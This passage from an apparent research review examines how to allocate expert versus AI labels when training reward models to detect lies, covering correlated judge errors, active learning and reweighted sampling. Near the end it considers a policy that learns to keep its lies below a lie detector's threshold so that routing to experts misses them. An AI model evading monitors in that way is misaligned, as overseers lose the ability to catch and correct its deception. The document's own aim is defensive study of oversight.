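RLTHF could make such an error worse. If the AI labeller usually prefers a certain kind of lie, the reward model learns that preference and ranks those labels near the top. RLTHF had people check fewer than 0.1% of comparisons from that region, so they would see almost none of these errors. In the few cases where the AI correctly preferred the truth, its label would conflict with the learned pattern and could fall to the bottom of the ranking, where the system reverses labels automatically. Nobody has tested RLTHF on deceptive responses,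 but this follows from how it ranks labels.

Different models often make the same errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true and trained linear probes on the models' activations. Comparing two models' probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors on false claims. In the remaining errors, both probes accepted the same false claim.

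Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. If two models wrongly accept shares e₁ and e₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation c, the share that both accept is

e₁e₂ + c · √(e₁(1 − e₁)) · √(e₂(1 − e₂))

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, that drop would reduce shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured change was similar, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, shared errors didn't fall at all.

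Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine AI judges from seven families with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and by Kohli's formula, three judges with the same average correlation would be worth about 1.7. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

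Finding these errors requires a way to choose among labels that no model disputes. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of both models to rank the claims that both had accepted. Depending on the dataset, 31–48% of the top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5–18% of claims chosen at random. Probes trained only to separate true claims from false ones ranked the accepted claims even better. But the classifier's AUC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65 on datasets unlike its training data. A lie detector trained on similar responses might likewise help experts find false answers that every AI judge accepts.

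## Statistical rules for dividing a label budget

RLTHF and WAPA select which AI labels to replace with human ones, but they don't determine how many human labels to buy or let a developer measure the errors that their selection misses. Statisticians and learning theorists have worked on all three problems, mostly for simpler tasks than training a chatbot. Their results support sending experts the examples where the cheap label is probably wrong. They also suggest that cheap labels are worth buying mainly when the budget is small, and that every example should have some chance of expert review.

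### Predicting where the cheap label is wrong

*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) gives the example of classifying medical images. A physician's labels are accurate but expensive, while a medical resident's are cheap but sometimes wrong. A model called the difference classifier predicts which images the two would label differently. The physician labels those images and the resident labels the rest. Detector routing is much like this, but uses a lie detector to predict deception instead of disagreement.

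Throughout, the algorithm keeps a set of candidate classifiers that fit the labels so far. It works in rounds:

1. The physician and the resident both label a random sample of the images on which the candidates disagree. The difference classifier trains on this sample.
2. The algorithm draws new images. If all the candidates agree on an image, it accepts their answer and buys no label.
3. If they disagree, the difference classifier decides whether the physician or the resident labels the image.
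4. The algorithm drops candidates that fit the new labels badly, halves its target error and starts the next round.

A false alarm from the difference classifier wastes one physician label, but a missed disagreement puts the resident's error into the training data. If the resident always misreads a certain kind of image, the final classifier learns the error however much data it gets. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore cap the share of missed disagreements first, at 1/256 of the target error in their proof. Among the difference classifiers that meet the cap, they choose the one that sends the fewest images to the physician.

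For a lie detector, this means first fixing a high TPR and then trying to reduce false alarms. Cundy and Gleave also put TPR first, advising a rate above 90%, but they did so because they were worried about a policy exploiting the missed lies.

The physician labels some images to train the difference classifier and others because the classifier flags them. If no candidate can classify every image correctly, the number of training labels grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the target error, and the number of labels for flagged images grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε². Halving ε doubles the former and quadruples the latter, so training becomes a small part of the total as ε shrinks. Training only on images where the candidates still disagree also saves labels. If they disagree on a tenth of all images, the difference classifier needs about a tenth as many labels as it would to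 cover them all.

Whether the resident saves any physician labels depends on where the resident makes mistakes. Mistakes on images that the candidates already agree about do no harm, because the algorithm never sends those images for labelling. If the mistakes cluster on borderline images, the algorithm eventually sends nearly all of those to the physician and saves labels only in the early rounds. Zhang and Chaudhuri also analyse a favourable case, in which images have d features, a straight boundary separates the classes, and the resident's mistakes are rare and predictable. The physician then labels about √d times fewer images, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is a factor of ten for 100 features. They ran no experiments.

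The savings depend on whether the developer can train a good difference classifier, a model that predicts where the resident and the physician will disagree. If the resident makes careless slips on a random 10% of images, nothing about an image shows whether the resident slipped, so the only way to miss few disagreements is to send every image to the physician.

Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, removed this assumption. Their algorithm sends a random share of the doubtful examples to the expert, each with a known probability P, and scores every candidate classifier by

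loss = error against cheap label + (1/P) × (error against expert label − error against cheap label)

The second term applies only to examples the expert reviewed. Suppose P is 0.1, and the expert rejects the cheap label on a reviewed example, but a candidate agrees with it. The loss is 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10, because this example represents ten like it, nine of which the expert didn't see. On average the loss equals the candidate's error against the expert's labels, even if the cheap labeller's mistakes follow a pattern.

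The algorithm also tests the cheap labeller at the start of each block of data and ignores its labels if they are too inaccurate. Bad cheap labels therefore can't raise the number of expert labels by more than a constant factor.

Chen and colleagues instead assume that the cheap labeller's error rate is fairly even across the doubtful examples. A labeller that is reliable except on convincing lies would violate this assumption. If it were wrong on 73% of comparisons that contain such a lie and on 5% of the others, the highest error rate would be about 15 times the lowest, and their bound would not guarantee any saving.

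Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm, which the proofs don't cover, on images of handwritten digits with added noise. When most of the cheap labels were correct, it saved up to 80% of expert labels. In a more realistic test, the cheap labels came from classifiers trained on images with other kinds of damage. The algorithm needed about 40% as many expert labels as random selection and 56% as many as choosing uncertain images, neither of which used cheap labels.

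### How many cheap labels to buy

These methods assume that cheap labels are worth having. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this by fixing the budget and varying how they spent it. They set notional prices of $1 for an expert label and 10 cents for a cheap one. The cheap labels came from a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, and the expert labels were the datasets' correct answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first on the cheap labels, then on expert labels for different examples. Much stronger models have since replaced both models.

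On average over five question-answering tasks, converted to yes-or-no form, the best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

- With $64 or less, the best choice was to buy only cheap labels.
- With $256 to $512, it was to buy a mixture.
- With about $1,024 or more, it was to buy only expert labels.

Mallen and Belrose explain this by how quickly each kind of label stops helping. At first, cheap labels improve the model even though some are wrong. Once the model has learned most of what it can from them, more cheap labels add little, and the next dollar is better spent on an expert label. A developer who can afford enough expert labels to finish training doesn't need the cheap ones.

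They also tried choosing which examples the expert should label. After training a model on the cheap labels, they picked the examples where its prediction was closest to 50%. The table compares this method with giving the expert random examples. The results are averaged over three tasks and use the best mixture of labels for each budget.

| Budget | Random examples to the expert | Uncertain examples to the expert |
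|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% (all labels cheap) | 70% (all labels cheap) |
| $257 | 77% (90% of labels cheap) | 79% (90% of labels cheap) |
| $1,025 | 82% (30% of labels cheap) | 82% (90% of labels cheap) |
| $4,097 | 87% (no cheap labels) | 87% (no cheap labels) |

Choosing examples made a difference only at $257, where the budget covers about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 expert ones, and the two-point gain is within the variation between runs. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, with no selection, raised accuracy by five points at $65 and by two at $1,025. At $1,025, cheap labels made up 30% of the random method's labels but used only about 4% of the budget, so this result is close to the all-expert rule.

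The dollar thresholds are specific to these tasks and models. The advantage of mixing cheap and expert labels shrank when the cheap labels were better. Larger models needed fewer expert labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 to 1,024 expert labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter Llama model knew but were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten expert labels, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted. For such models, buying only expert labels was best at every budget the researchers could test.

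Newer evidence also favours expert labels when the number of labels is equal. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), four models scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher when trained on 1,497 human labels than when trained on 1,497 AI labels. (F1 combines the share of relevant tweets found with the share of flagged tweets that are relevant.) Training on 11,451 AI labels, 7.6 times as many, narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

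But the AI labels cost less than 70 cents altogether. The human labels would have cost about $150 at 10 cents each, the lowest price Liu and colleagues reported for human annotation, so a developer with $5 would still do better to buy AI labels.

It may also be worth keeping only some of the cheap labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites several studies in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels still did worse than those trained on true labels, and proposes learning which of the weaker model's labels to trust.

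In the earlier example, detector routing uses 18,000 expert labels. If those were enough to train a good reward model alone, the developer could discard the low-cost labels and remove the reward for undetected lies. In Mallen and Belrose's yes-or-no tasks, about a thousand expert labels made low-cost ones unnecessary. The number is probably much higher for preference labels, which have to cover many qualities across many subjects, and Mallen and Belrose caution that their results may not carry over to tasks with open-ended answers. Their low-cost labeller was also a small model that made mistakes without anyone trying to fool it.

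### Giving every example a chance of review

Survey statisticians have a method between detector routing and random checks. It gives every example some chance of selection and more informative examples a higher chance. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the reweighting this method relies on to a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson.

In the modern version, from Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès's *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), a cheap rating G is available for every example and an expert rating H for some. If π is an example's chance of expert review, the estimate of the average expert rating is

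average of [ G + (H − G) × (1/π if the expert reviewed the example, 0 if not) ]

If an example has a 10% chance of expert review, its correction counts ten times when the expert reviews it and not at all otherwise, so the correction is right on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any review probabilities π, as long as they are all above zero. A poor choice of π only makes the estimate noisier.

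The best π follows from a short calculation. Let u be the expected squared error of the cheap rating on an example, which is simply the chance of a mistake when ratings are right or wrong. Let c be the cost of an expert review. The example adds u × (1/π − 1) to the variance that comes from not reviewing everything. Raising π by a small amount δ reduces this by uδ/π² and costs cδ, so each dollar removes u/(cπ²) of variance. If that figure were higher for one example than for another, the developer could do better by moving money between them. At the best allocation it is the same for all, which gives

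π = k × √(u / c)

where the budget determines k, and π cannot exceed 1. If one cheap label has a 64% chance of being wrong and another has a 4% chance, the first example should be four times as likely to get a review, not 16 times. If its review also costs 16 times as much, the two should be equally likely.

To illustrate, suppose the low-cost labeller in the earlier example believes all 1,000 responses, so its label is wrong for 64% of the 125 flagged responses and 2.3% of the other 875. The developer wants to know how often the labeller is wrong and can afford 125 expert reviews on average.

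| | Random checks | Detector routing | Unequal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of review, flagged | 12.5% | 100% | 43% |
| Chance of review, unflagged | 12.5% | 0% | 8.1% |
| Lies reviewed, on average | 12.5 | 80 | 36 |
| Average estimate of the error rate (truth: 10%) | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Typical random error | 2.6 points | None, but always 2 points too low | 1.8 points |

Random checks would need about 232 reviews to match the precision of reviewing comparisons with unequal probabilities. Detector routing still finds more than twice as many lies, so the best allocation for measuring errors isn't the best one for correcting them. WAPA ranks comparisons by the same expected squared error, but it always selects the top-ranked comparisons for human labeling, so those labels can't give an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

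Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how the total number of expert reviews should depend on prices. If every example has the same chance of review, the best chance is

√( (cost of cheap rating / cost of expert rating) × E / (V − E) )

where E is the average squared error of the cheap ratings and V is the variance of the expert's. With V = 0.25 and E = 0.10, experts should review 26% of examples if their ratings cost ten times as much as cheap ones, and 8% if they cost 100 times as much. As E approaches V, the cheap ratings become useless and the developer should collect only expert ones. A low-cost labeller who believed every lie in data with a 10% lie rate would fail this test, since E would be 0.10 and V only 0.09.

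Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's. A small Gemma model gave the cheap ratings, and the majority verdict of ten Gemini evaluations served as the expensive one. Varying each comparison's chance of getting an expensive rating reached a typical error of five percentage points for about 40% of the cost of using only expensive ratings. Most of this saving came from combining the two kinds of rating. Varying the chance did little better than keeping it fixed, except on data that the team had filtered to contain only the easiest and hardest comparisons. Knowing the cheap ratings' true errors would often have helped much more, so the method's main weakness was predicting those errors.

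Bad predictions can make unequal sampling worse than random checks. Suppose the developer gives one kind of response a 1% chance of review because the cheap labeller seems reliable on it. If an expert finds a lie in one of those responses, it counts as 100 lies, and the estimate jumps. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found this problem in survey data when the predictions came from a model with little training.

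The remedy is to blend the calculated chances with a uniform chance. For example, blending a 1% chance equally with a uniform 12.5% chance, by taking the square root of their product, gives about 3.5%. The lie then counts 28 times instead of 100. The method estimates the best blend from an initial batch of expert labels, while allowing for errors in its own predictions. Across five datasets, including census records and labels for misinformation, it was almost never worse than uniform or unblended sampling.

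*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used a similar approach to estimate how much private grant money for US universities is for research. The data covered $126.4 billion in grants, with 121,070 different descriptions of their purpose. Three language models and a rule-based classifier labelled every description, and people read 651 of them. With 100 human labels, including those used to learn where the AI labels fail, a two-stage version of the rule had a 42% lower typical error than choosing descriptions in proportion to their dollar value. The simpler method would need about three times as many labels to match that. The rule did worse than the simpler method when the predictions were badly calibrated.

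The estimated total varied by $3.93 billion depending on which of the three readers supplied the human labels. That variation was 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval, so agreeing on what the experts should count would improve the estimate more than better sampling would.

### Buying true labels or preferences

Under the methods so far, an example either gets an expert label or gets none. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds a third option. Two AI models each predict an answer for every example, at no cost. The developer can pay a person to find the true answer, or pay less for a preference, a judgement of which prediction is closer to the truth. For instance, a content moderator could investigate a post fully or just say which of two AI risk ratings looks more accurate.

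Their method, preference-calibrated active learning (PCAL), estimates a quantity such as the effect of one variable on another. It has four steps:

1. Using an initial batch of examples with true labels, PCAL estimates how the variance of the final answer would depend on the chance that each example gets a true label (α₁) or only a preference (α₂). It then searches for the chances that minimize this variance within the budget.
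2. It assigns each new example at random, using those chances, and the developer buys the labels.
3. It computes a first estimate from the examples with true labels, weighting each by 1/α₁.
4. It corrects this estimate using the preferences and AI predictions. A multiplier, calculated on a separate part of the data, shrinks the correction if it turns out to be unhelpful.

The trade-off is easiest to see when every example has the same chances and the corrections are accurate. The variance is then proportional to

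(e₁ − e₂) / α₁ + (e₂ − e₃) / (α₁ + α₂) + e₃

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ measure the information in a true label, in a preference together with the AI predictions, and in the predictions alone. Preferences are worth buying if the price of a true label, in units of the price of a preference, is more than (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃).

Suppose a true label adds 10 units of information to the AI predictions and a preference adds 4. Preferences are worth buying if a true label costs more than 2.5 times as much as a preference. If it costs ten times as much, and the budget for 1,000 examples would cover 100 true labels, the best purchase is about 87 true labels and 127 preferences. Compared with buying only true labels, this reduces the part of the variance that depends on the purchase by about 13%.

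Some true labels are always necessary. As α₁ approaches zero, the first term grows without limit, however many preferences the developer buys. Only a true label can reveal an error that two AI models share. For example, if the models rate a request's politeness at 15 and 17 and the true score is 8, a preference shows that 15 is closer but not that both are far too high.

Dong and colleagues prove that PCAL's variance approaches the lowest possible for a given budget if its models of the missing information are accurate. Even if the models are inaccurate, with enough data PCAL does essentially no worse than spending the whole budget on true labels for random examples.

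In simulations and on 5,512 online requests with human politeness scores, PCAL gave narrower 90% confidence intervals than buying only true labels, and the intervals contained the right value about 90% of the time. In the simulations, most of the narrowing came from using a mixture of labels, and adapting the chances to each example narrowed the intervals only slightly more.

The comparison leaves out the initial batch. For the politeness data, this batch had 1,000 requests with true labels and the main stage had 2,000 requests, so a developer starting from nothing would save much less. Dong and colleagues also calculated the preferences from the known scores, which made every preference correct. Their theory requires correct preferences because it assumes that the true answer and the two predictions fully determine each preference. A labeller who prefers a convincing lie violates this assumption,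 so PCAL doesn't show how to use preferences from people who can be fooled.

### From estimates to training

Reweighting could also change how many random checks are needed to train an honest model. The earlier requirement that experts review at least a third of lies assumes that every label counts equally, but a loss like Chen and colleagues' could give expert corrections more weight. Suppose 12,000 of 120,000 responses are lies, and experts review a random 10% of all responses. They would see about 1,200 lies, and each correction would count ten times. On average, the reward model would receive the same training signal as if experts had reviewed everything. This would take 12,000 expert labels, instead of the 40,000 needed to check a third of the responses.

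The signal would be noisy because it would depend on a few heavily weighted labels, and a large reward model might memorize those labels instead of learning a general rule. None of the studies in this section trained a reward model or a policy, so the idea remains untested for preference learning.

They also worked with fixed collections of examples, whereas a policy changes its responses during training. Suppose the policy in the 1,000-response example learns to keep its lies below the detector's threshold, so that none of the 100 lies is flagged. Detector routing would find none of them. Sampling with unequal chances would still give each lie an 8.1% chance of review, and the estimated lie rate would still average 10%, though its typical error would rise from 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points. The developer would probably notice the problem, but only if it kept paying for expert reviews of the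 policy's new responses.
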